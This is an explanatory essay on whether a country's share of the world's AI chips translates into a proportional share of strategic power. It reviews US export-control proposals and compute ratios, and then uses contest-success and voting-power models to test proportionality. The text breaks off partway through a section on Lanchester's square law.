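# Does a share of the world's AI compute give a proportional share of strategic power?

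## Compute, strategic power and the argument against proportionality

In AI policy, compute means the computing power of the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI systems. The United States holds most of it, and China is a distant second. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, at first with the stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. Some proposals for managing the rivalry go further and specify how much compute each state or firm may hold. Whether dividing compute this way also divides power depends on how chips turn into AI capability, and on how capability turns into the means to coerce a rival or hold it off. A state with a tenth of the chips could end up with a tenth of the power, almost none, or much more than a tenth.

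### What the chips do

AI chips are processors that carry out many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

Developers use these chips for research, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to slightly improve its predictions. A large training run uses tens of thousands of closely networked chips or more, often for months, and produces a file containing the final parameters. Inference uses that file to run the model, and every answer to a user and every step of an AI agent's work requires new computation. Roughly, more training compute produces a more capable model,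 while more inference compute lets more copies of it run at once or lets each copy spend longer on a problem.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a two-part estimate in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. In the half on demand, Nick Corvino estimates that all of China's inference, from chatbots to surveillance, would keep about 237,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy around the clock. Chips in service run at perhaps 55% of capacity, so inference requires about 431,000 installed chips. Training and research need another 128,000 or so, which brings the total to less than 560,000. Corvino reaches his final figure of 2.8 million only by assuming that a fifth of the whole Chinese fleet is at work at any moment, a percentage he admits people contest.

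### Why governments count chips

Proposals to divide compute lean on three properties that algorithms and data mostly lack: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Compute is detectable because AI data centres are large. The largest now planned will draw gigawatts of electricity, as much as a medium-sized city, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Compute is also excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using it. Data centre operators can refuse outsiders access to their chips, and new chips depend on very few firms: ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for fabrication, and Nvidia for most of the designs. A government with influence over those firms has a say in whom they supply. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, speaking in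 ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, therefore calls compute the most governable of AI's three main inputs.

Analysts can measure the quantity of compute in a mixed stock of chips with one unit, because every chip has a rated speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the same figure for one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts a million of them as about 2.3 million H100e.

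A country's compute is hard to count when that country does not want it counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. Estimates of domestic production also differ widely. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) cites this disagreement as a serious obstacle to any policy built on ratios. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's estimate, is confident of his total only to within an order of magnitude, which is precise enough to show that the United States is far ahead but not to police a limit of 15%.

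### A share of what?

The American lead over China is about 3 to 1, 7 to 1, 10 to 1 or 30 to 1, depending on what one counts.

The 3 to 1 ratio comes from counting chips without adjusting for their quality. CSIS, a Washington think tank, projected in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. CSIS warns that the gap in compute is larger because the American chips are better. AI Frontiers weights each country's stock by the effectiveness of its chips and gets a ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 for April 2026. The two estimates differ in date and method, but together they suggest that the average American chip is about three times as effective as the average Chinese one. A treaty that allowed both states the same number of chips could therefore leave the United States with about three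 times as much compute as China.

Weighting by performance also requires choosing which kind of performance to measure. Epoch AI says that its H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. Inference depends more on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch published an index of how many agent tasks a chip could serve at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity on that measure had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for ordinary compute. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounts for much of the difference, with about 73% of inference capacity but only 50% of peak compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

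US rules bar the main Blackwell chips from export to China, so this matters for any split. Take a state that has no Blackwells and whose stock otherwise resembles the rest of the world's. If it holds 10% of global compute in H100e, it has only about 5% of the capacity to run agents. (The index is theoretical. When Epoch checked it on one large model, a top Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted throughput.)

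National shares of compute also depend on whether chips are counted by location, use or ownership. Epoch AI's newest figures on location, published on 27 October 2026, give the United States 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, including domestically made chips, which is where the 7 to 1 ratio comes from. The American share is growing. It was 78% of new supply in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that draws on the same data. But location is a poor guide to use, because customers can rent chips over the internet, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions about its own national totals. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of their data centres are abroad.

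Measures of a country's compute differ most when chips are rented. In the *Lithography Lever* interview, Zakaria put China's stock of Chinese-designed chips at around a million H100e in October 2026, against more than 30 million for the United States, which gives the 30 to 1 ratio. Chinese firms could use almost another million remotely, through data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and China also has Nvidia chips that it bought or smuggled in. With all of these included, the interviewer's worst case for the United States was 10 to 1. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents counts as Malaysian by location and Chinese by use, and its owner may be from a third country. Washington has begun to limit compute by use, with a November 2026 rule that caps how much Chinese firms may rent. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting supplies two-fifths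 of China's total compute.

National totals also combine chips that no single project controls. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. For CSIS, the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match its American rivals. A country can do that even if its total is far smaller.

### Strategic power

Strategic power is the ability to get one's way despite a rival's resistance, or to resist a rival, by force, threat or denial. Denial means making an attack fail or withholding something the rival needs. Revenue, prestige and high model test scores count as strategic power only where a state can use them as leverage.

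A state can have one of the two abilities in the definition without the other. Resisting often takes fewer resources than imposing, so a state that cannot impose its will on a rival may still be impossible to coerce, as small nuclear powers have found. How much power a 10% share of compute gives therefore depends on whether the state is trying to impose or to resist.

The extreme case of strategic power is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, quotes his definition, which is technological and other advantages sufficient for an actor to "achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious route, but the paper examines another, in which the leading country's economy outgrows everyone else's. Power can be far out of proportion to compute without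 anyone coming near this very high threshold.

### The argument that a small share buys little

The case against proportionality has four premises. Different authors supply different parts of it.

1. Some strategic advantages require a minimum scale of compute.
2. Above that scale compute has increasing returns: doubling it more than doubles what it produces.
3. AI systems speed up AI research, so whoever starts ahead pulls further ahead.
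4. The leader can turn its capability into power before others catch up.

If these hold, a minority share of compute gives far less than a proportional share of power, and an agreed split that looks fair will either settle the contest in the larger holder's favor or be unstable. It is unstable if a few extra percentage points of compute would bring a large gain, because each side then has reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Even an equal split can be unstable in this way.

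The usual evidence for a minimum scale is the growth of training runs. CSIS says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) and expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030. Suppose a run takes a million chips, and two states split four million between them 80/20. The larger state can do three runs at once, while the smaller, with 800,000 chips, would need 25% longer than scheduled to finish one. So the premise also needs a reason why finishing late, or with a somewhat weaker model, is nearly as bad as not finishing at all.

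Increasing returns would arise because a developer can train a model once and then run it on every chip it has. With twice the compute, it can train a better model and run twice as many copies. If each copy is worth more, their total value more than doubles.

The premise about research has a commercial form and a more dramatic one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the commercial form: data centres that open sooner give a developer more compute for training and research, better models bring in customers and money, and the same models serve as tools for building their successors. Forethought works out the dramatic form for whole economies. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. Forethought's alternative is a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy, which gives

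Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Start one country at 2 and the other at 1. By the time the larger has doubled, to 4, the smaller has reached only 1.33, and the ratio has gone from 2 to 3. When the larger reaches 10 the ratio is 6, and it keeps climbing without limit. The equation describes output and not compute, and it assumes no trade and no copying between the two. It does show how a modest lead could become an overwhelming one with nobody breaking an agreement.

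Minimum scale, increasing returns or research feedback alone would be enough to make AI capability disproportionate to compute. Whichever of these holds, the argument also needs the premise about conversion. If a lead lasts six months but turning new capability into working weapons or defences takes two years, the lead may yield no power.

### The argument that a small share buys a lot

Opponents can draw the opposite conclusion from the same chip counts. If each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, the smaller holder, who has made fewer doublings, is less far behind than the ratio of chips suggests. A fixed share of a growing total also grows. The *AI Index Report* puts world compute at 17.1 million H100e, having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A tenth of that is 1.7 million, nearly seventy times the number of chips CSIS gives for GPT-4. Minimum scale shuts out the holder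 of a tenth only if the minimum rises as fast as the total.

Copying works in the same direction, because followers can adopt discoveries that the leader had to make. Forethought says this is the objection to its own argument that it finds hardest to answer. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers adopted and improved American training techniques. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its methods from spreading, and it doubts the country would make that effort.

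The last strand of the argument is deterrence. CSIS compares compute to nuclear weapons because China needs enough of it, not parity, and holds that China already has enough to match the largest American training runs of the time. CSIS expects this to fail in the long run, when competing requires millions of chips, so whether a minority share is enough depends on the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage share of world compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline, much as oil exporters can threaten to cut supply. That threat works only against people who depend on those chips. Malaysia might be able to use it against its foreign tenants, but a state that uses all its compute at home has no such supply to withhold, so its deterrent has to come from what it can do with the chips.

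## Proposals to divide compute by number

When US officials have put numbers on compute, they have mostly done so to limit what other countries may buy or rent. The US controls exports of the best chips, so it can set these limits without anyone else's agreement. It usually sets them to preserve its own lead. The main alternative is a draft treaty that would hold every country to the same ceiling. The numbers are hard to compare directly because some are ratios between national stocks of chips, one is a ratio of sales of a single product, some are fixed quantities per country, and the draft treaty limits the size of a training run.

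### Ratios that keep a lead

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's, or about 9% of the two countries' combined total (House Select Committee on China, 2025). China's total would include the chips it makes as well as those it imports, and the Commerce Department would approve or refuse export licences according to how much the exports would add to it. Moolenaar also wanted to limit quality, so that American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than the best it makes in commercial quantities.

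Moolenaar wants an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" between the United States and China. Limiting China to a fixed 10% of the American stock would widen the gap only in absolute terms. If the American stock grows from 20 million H100e to 60 million, China's allowance grows from 2 million to 6 million. The gap triples, but the ratio is still 10 to 1. He proposes 10% rather than zero because he wants Chinese developers to stay dependent on American hardware.

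The United States can enforce the limit only by restricting exports, so it would miss the target if Chinese factories alone made more than a tenth of what the United States adds, even if it refused every export licence. China is a long way from that level. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. On that estimate, if the 10% applied to one year's new chips, American exports could fill most of the allowance.

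In April 2026, eight months after the letter, Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act, or *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which halved his proposed limit. The bill would have the Commerce Department presume against any licence that raised adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the hardware in the United States. It counts China together with Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other listed countries, and includes chips that their companies rent abroad. The 5% limit would apply separately to each of several measures, among them processing power and memory. This addresses a weakness of limits based on a single measure, which can let a state stay under a cap on raw speed while building up a large capacity for inference.

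China alone probably already has more than 5% of the American total. AI Frontiers estimates the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at 9 to 1 or 12 to 1, which puts China between 8% and 11%. The SCALE Act would therefore at first be close to an export ban. *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) gives the bill's aim as denying competitors "the ability to achieve parity", which a much higher limit would also do.

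In AI Frontiers, Tan and Phillips-Robins, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, propose that Washington aim for a ratio of American to Chinese compute of 8 or 9 to 1. They chose this range because it is slightly below the current ratio, which leaves room for substantial chip sales without giving China a large gain. They would let American firms sell China chips as good as the latest ones widely available from Chinese makers, but no better.

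They also expect the estimates behind any ratio to be wrong. If the government updates its count of Chinese compute once a year, as Moolenaar suggests, one bad estimate would lead it to wrongly approve or block a year's worth of orders, and any chips it approved would stay in use for several years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the 2023 controls. The choice of ratio should therefore depend partly on which error the government would rather risk. A government that mainly fears Chinese progress should pick a stricter ratio than its best estimate suggests, and one that mainly fears losing sales should pick a looser one.

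The ratio in force is much more generous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set it in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory, provided that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers. The limit applies to each chip model separately and counts shipments from the day that model first went on sale in the United States.

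A 50% limit on H200s therefore doesn't give China half as much compute as the United States. Its effect on the total depends on how many H200s American customers bought. According to AI Frontiers, the limit could allow as many as 2 million sales to China. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e and China has 2 million. Adding 2 million H200s would double the Chinese stock and cut the American lead from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1. If BIS later approved every new chip on the same terms, the lead would move towards 2 to 1, even before counting the chips China makes for itself. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, a goal that almost any American lead would meet.

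| Proposal or rule | What it counts | Limit | Share of the combined total at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of August 2025 (House Select Committee on China) | China's own chips plus imports | 10% of the US aggregate | 9% |
| SCALE Act (U.S. House of Representatives) | Hardware in all listed adversary countries, or accessible to their firms | 5% of hardware in the US | 5% |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan (AI Frontiers) | National stocks, weighted by chip effectiveness | 8 or 9 to 1 | 10–11% |
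| Rule of January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Shipments of one chip model since its US launch | 50% of US shipments | 33% of that model |

Beijing has limited sales of the H200 as much as Washington has. The US government cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August the allowance had risen to 100,000 per company, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s then accumulated in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*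 that Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips in November. Nvidia has not publicly explained why.

Beijing restricts these imports because it wants its companies to use Chinese processors. This leaves China with less compute now, but Washington can't cut off the supply of chips made in China. A government that thinks this way prefers a smaller share that it controls to a larger one that depends on a rival's licences, but both kinds of chip count equally in a ratio of stocks.

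### Fixed allowances for other countries

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration compute for most of the world through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could have unlimited chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (Mondaq, 2025), and could as much as double it by making security commitments to the US government.

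US export rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has roughly 15,800 TPP, so the default allowance comes to about 50,000 H100s. This is twice the number of GPUs that CSIS gives for the training of GPT-4, but 0.3% of the *AI Index Report*'s world total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The default did not depend on a country's size, so India had the same allowance as Luxembourg.

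The framework also limited where companies could put their chips. Cloud providers that wanted a single authorisation to build data centres around the world had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group (*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, Mondaq, 2025). Moolenaar later suggested a looser limit that would let each large American cloud company keep up to 49% of its advanced compute overseas.

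The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the framework's purpose as keeping critical technology onshore while making sure "the world's AI runs on American rails". A tight cap serves the first aim by keeping advanced training at home, but it works against the second by giving the countries under it a reason to look for other suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

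Individual deals replaced the framework. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes a May 2025 deal in which the Trump administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Each year's allowance is ten times the framework's default.

Moolenaar argued that such deals should specify total computing power rather than the number of chips, because each new generation of chips does more work. If the best available chip became twice as fast every two years, 500,000 of them would provide four times as much compute after four years. His letter, also from the House Select Committee on China (2025), proposes that no country without a US defence treaty should host more than 10% of the world's compute for training frontier models (the most capable of their time). A percentage limit adjusts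 automatically as chips improve, but applying it requires knowing the world total.

The first chips under the UAE deal arrived only in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). Two months later, Washington let the Emirati government and approved companies import AI chips without licences, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran as a reason. G42, the country's main AI company, can buy freely for at least nine months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The UAE gained access to compute by being militarily useful, so in this case power led to compute rather than the reverse.

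### Rented chips

All these limits need a rule for chips that sit in one country and work for a company from another. Until recently American rules mostly followed the hardware. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips therefore rented them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). (BIS now maintains that its rules had prohibited this since 2023, which surprised a good many people in the business.)

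BIS's November 2026 rule sets its threshold by customer instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent out more than this had 90 days to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, so it can apply even when no Chinese company has access to the chips.

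The 12 million figure is the point at which a licence becomes necessary, not a quota for China, and BIS decides each application separately. The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that share work, so on its face a company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without reaching it. Chips scattered this way would be much less useful for a large training run than 7,000 in one place.

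Rented chips make up a large part of China's compute, but ChinaTalk's estimates of the share differ. The one given earlier was two-fifths, while another ChinaTalk analysis puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's total compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The same analysis reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the rented stock.

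Whether China complies with Moolenaar's 10% limit can depend on how the chips it uses remotely are counted. In the 10 to 1 case from the *Lithography Lever* interview, China had roughly 3 million H100e, nearly a third of it remote. That puts China at about 7% of the American total if chips are counted by location and at the full 10% if they are counted by use.

The November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent compute there, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. The rule also exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which pick the videos or products to show someone. The largest Chinese-linked sites in Malaysia belong to DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous reading of the exemption could let a lot of compute through,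 since chips that rank videos can also run language models.

Nvidia has a quota too. It told data centre operators in November that non-Chinese companies must make up 51% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This does little to limit China's total compute, because an operator can double its Chinese business as long as it also doubles its other business.

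### Equal ceilings on training

A division can also limit what everyone does with chips, however many they own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this sort from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until it can be done safely.

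The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

These limits fit together reasonably well. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach 10²² FLOP and break the monitoring rule in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

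Under the ceiling, a larger share of compute gives almost no advantage in training. If a run could use every chip a country had at full efficiency, a country with a million H100s would reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes, and one with 100,000 would reach it in less than three hours. Real runs are less efficient, but both countries could still train the largest model the treaty permits. The country with more chips could run ten times as many copies of it. A treaty like this would therefore leave inference capacity roughly as unequal as the stocks of chips, and states could continue to compete through inference.

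The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. But the same ceiling would allow more capable models if methods kept improving. According to Egan, the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a permitted run could match R1 after 16 months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a data center. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their plan and that the political will does not yet exist.

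### Splits meant to be fair

A fair division of compute needs a principle for deciding who gets what, and two obvious candidates give very different answers. By Epoch AI's figures for where chips are located, parity between the United States and China would require China's stock to grow about sevenfold or the United States to shut down six of every seven chips. Dividing by population would give the United States about 4% of the world's compute instead of 72%, China about 17% instead of 10%, and India slightly more than China. The world's 17.1 million H100 equivalents would come to one for every 480 people.

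Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a version for individuals called "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a slice of an AI system's computing capacity to use, sell or donate. The right to sell would spread the income from compute, but a rich government or company could buy up the slices and have as much control as before.

Equal quotas for companies have a similar problem. The United States allowed each of ten approved Chinese buyers up to 75,000 H200s, so China's total depended on how many companies Washington approved. Twenty buyers could have bought 1.5 million chips. Similarly, under the Diffusion Framework's equal allowances, a group of countries that pooled their chips could have had several times the compute of a larger country on its own.

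### What the numbers assume about power

Proposals for a ratio assume that relative compute is what matters. Phillips-Robins and Tan justify this by arguing that more compute supports more research, serves more customers and gives the US government more influence over how the world develops and uses AI. These benefits plausibly grow with compute, but none of them makes a ratio of 9 to 1 much better than 7 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan take their number from the current ratio. Moolenaar's letter doesn't explain the choice of 10%, and the text of his bill doesn't explain the choice of 5%. Neither document connects its figure to what China could or couldn't do with that much compute.

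Capping a country's compute at a fixed ratio also assumes that 2 million chips against 20 million is equivalent to 20 million against 200 million, which is a poor assumption if some dangerous capability requires a fixed amount of compute. With stocks growing 3.3-fold a year, a country held to a tenth of the American total would reach today's American level in about two years, so the cap would only delay such a capability.

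Fixed allowances are based on the opposite assumption, that some absolute amount of compute is safe. The Diffusion Framework's cap of 50,000 H100s would have become a smaller share of the world's compute every year, which makes sense if the worry is that a country could train a frontier model. If the worry is that a country could gain a specific capability, the cap becomes less effective over time, because better methods let the same chips do more.

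Egan, like the Carnegie paper, expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself. If she is right, the gap in capability would grow even if the ratio of compute stayed fixed, and China's 9% share would be worth less and less. That would suit Moolenaar but would be a serious problem for any agreement that needed China's consent. Scher and colleagues avoid the question by proposing to ban the largest training runs and restrict the research, since they think the winner of this race would be in as much danger as the loser.

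## What it would mean for power to be proportional to a share

Checking whether a tenth of the compute gives a tenth of the power requires a number for power as well as for compute. Economists who study conflict measure power as the chance of beating a rival in contests such as wars, lawsuits, lobbying and election campaigns. A formula that converts each side's resources into its chance of winning is called a contest success function.

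### The ratio formula

The standard formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbyists spend money competing for a prize such as a government licence. If two rivals commit resources C₁ and C₂, their chances of winning are in the ratio

p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)ᵐ

For a rival with a share s of the total, this becomes

p = sᵐ / (sᵐ + (1 − s)ᵐ)

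The exponent m determines how strongly a larger share improves the chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called it the "mass effect parameter", and later writers such as Hausken (2016) call it decisiveness. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share, which is what proportionality means here. The larger holder's chance is greater than its share when m is above 1 and smaller when m is below 1. As m approaches 0, each side's chance approaches one half.

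| Split | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 75/25 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 7 to 1 | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.96% |

Each entry is the larger side's chance of winning. The last row is the American lead over China when chips are counted by location. In that row, China's chance is more than one in four if m is 0.5, one in eight if m is 1, and about one in 2,400 if m is 4. So a government offered an eighth of the compute can't tell what the offer is worth without some idea of m.

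The exponent m covers every step from chips to outcome. If AI capability grows as compute to the power a, and the odds of winning grow as capability to the power b, then m is a × b. If a is 0.5 and b is 2, m is 1. Strategic power would then be proportional to compute even though neither step is, because diminishing returns in AI development would cancel out the disproportionate advantage that the contest gives the more capable side.

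The value p can also be either a chance of taking the whole prize or a guaranteed share of a prize that the rivals divide, as *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) explains. If m = 1, a state with a quarter of the compute has either a 25% chance of total victory or a guaranteed quarter of the influence. Most governments would much prefer the guaranteed quarter, since the alternative is a 75% chance of losing everything. The all-or-nothing reading suits a race for a decisive strategic advantage, and the shared-prize reading suits something like influence over technical standards.

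Tullock's formula is a convenient guess that also has principled arguments behind it. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derived it from a few axioms. The key axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, means that the odds between two contestants depend only on their own efforts. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya later sorted the derivations of such formulas into four types and found that all four can lead to the family that includes Tullock's. The axioms don't determine m, so its value has to come from evidence about the particular contest.

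### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

To get the ratio formula, Skaperdas also had to assume that multiplying everyone's resources by the same number leaves their chances unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls this scale invariance. A cap at 10% of the American stock relies on the same assumption.

If one assumes instead that adding the same amount to each side leaves the chances unchanged, the result is a different formula, which Hirshleifer proposed for conflicts where the absolute gap matters:

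p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)])

Here k has the same role that m had before. With a 60/40 split and k at 0.04, the larger side wins 60% of the time if the two sides have 50 units between them, a gap of 10. Its chance rises to 69% with 100 units, a gap of 20, and to 83% with 200 units, a gap of 40. Doubling the total has almost the same effect as doubling m in the ratio formula. Near an even split, the two formulas give nearly the same chances when m equals k times half the total.

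This would matter a lot for an agreement that fixed each side's share of compute, because total compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. If k stayed constant, a 60/40 split that gave the larger holder a 60% chance this year would give it 79% next year and 99% the year after, even if neither side broke the agreement. But k might well fall as chips become plentiful and each one matters less. If k fell as fast as total compute grew, the chances would again depend only on the shares.

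The formulas also give the weakest side different chances. Under the ratio formula, a side that commits nothing has no chance against a rival that commits anything. Under the difference formula, with k at 0.02, it has a 12% chance against a rival that commits 100 units. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula was more realistic where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He thought the ratio formula suited a uniform battlefield with full information. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun explain that the usual models assume luck scales each side's effort up or down by a percentage, while Hirshleifer's assumes luck adds or subtracts an amount. They consider either assumption plausible, depending on the case.

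The point at which adding chips helps a side most depends on the formula. In the difference formula, it is when both sides have equal amounts. In the ratio formula with m = 2, it is when the side has about 58% as much as its rival. If m is 1 or less in that formula, each addition helps less than the one before. Hirshleifer preferred the difference formula for war because a force slightly larger than the enemy's seems to do far better than one slightly smaller. He cited a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War by the military historian T. N. Dupuy, which put the turning point close to equal forces. Dupuy attributed the small departure from equality to German units being more effective man for man.

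### Votes and quotas

Skaperdas's independence axiom fails when a third party can join one side. The clearest case is a vote in which members have different weights and a proposal needs a fixed total, or quota, to pass.

Suppose three members have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two members can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so the member with a weight of 2 is as useful to a coalition as either of the others. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. Each member here has two such coalitions, so each has a third of the power. If one point moves from the second member to the first, the weights become 50, 48 and 2. The two smaller members can no longer win together, and the index gives 60% of the power to the largest member and 20% to each of the others. With only two members, at 51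 and 49, the larger decides everything and the smaller has no power.

Imagine an international body that voted on large training runs, with votes allotted by where the world's AI chips are. On Epoch AI's figures the United States would have 72 votes, China 10 and everyone else 18. Treat everyone else as one bloc. China's share of voting power would then depend on the quota in a rather odd way:

| Quota | United States | China | Everyone else |
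|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 85 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 91 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

China has a tenth of the votes at every quota in the table, but its share of the power is never a tenth. A negotiator for China would do better to argue about the quota than to seek a few more chips.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, a poor assumption for states that are allies or enemies. It also requires a rule that everyone obeys. Without such a rule, a quota applies to compute only if some capability requires a fixed amount of compute and the holders can pool their chips.

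### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War why the larger of two forces should win so heavily. Let A and B be the numbers of ships on each side, and α and β the rates at which one ship of each destroys enemy ships. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

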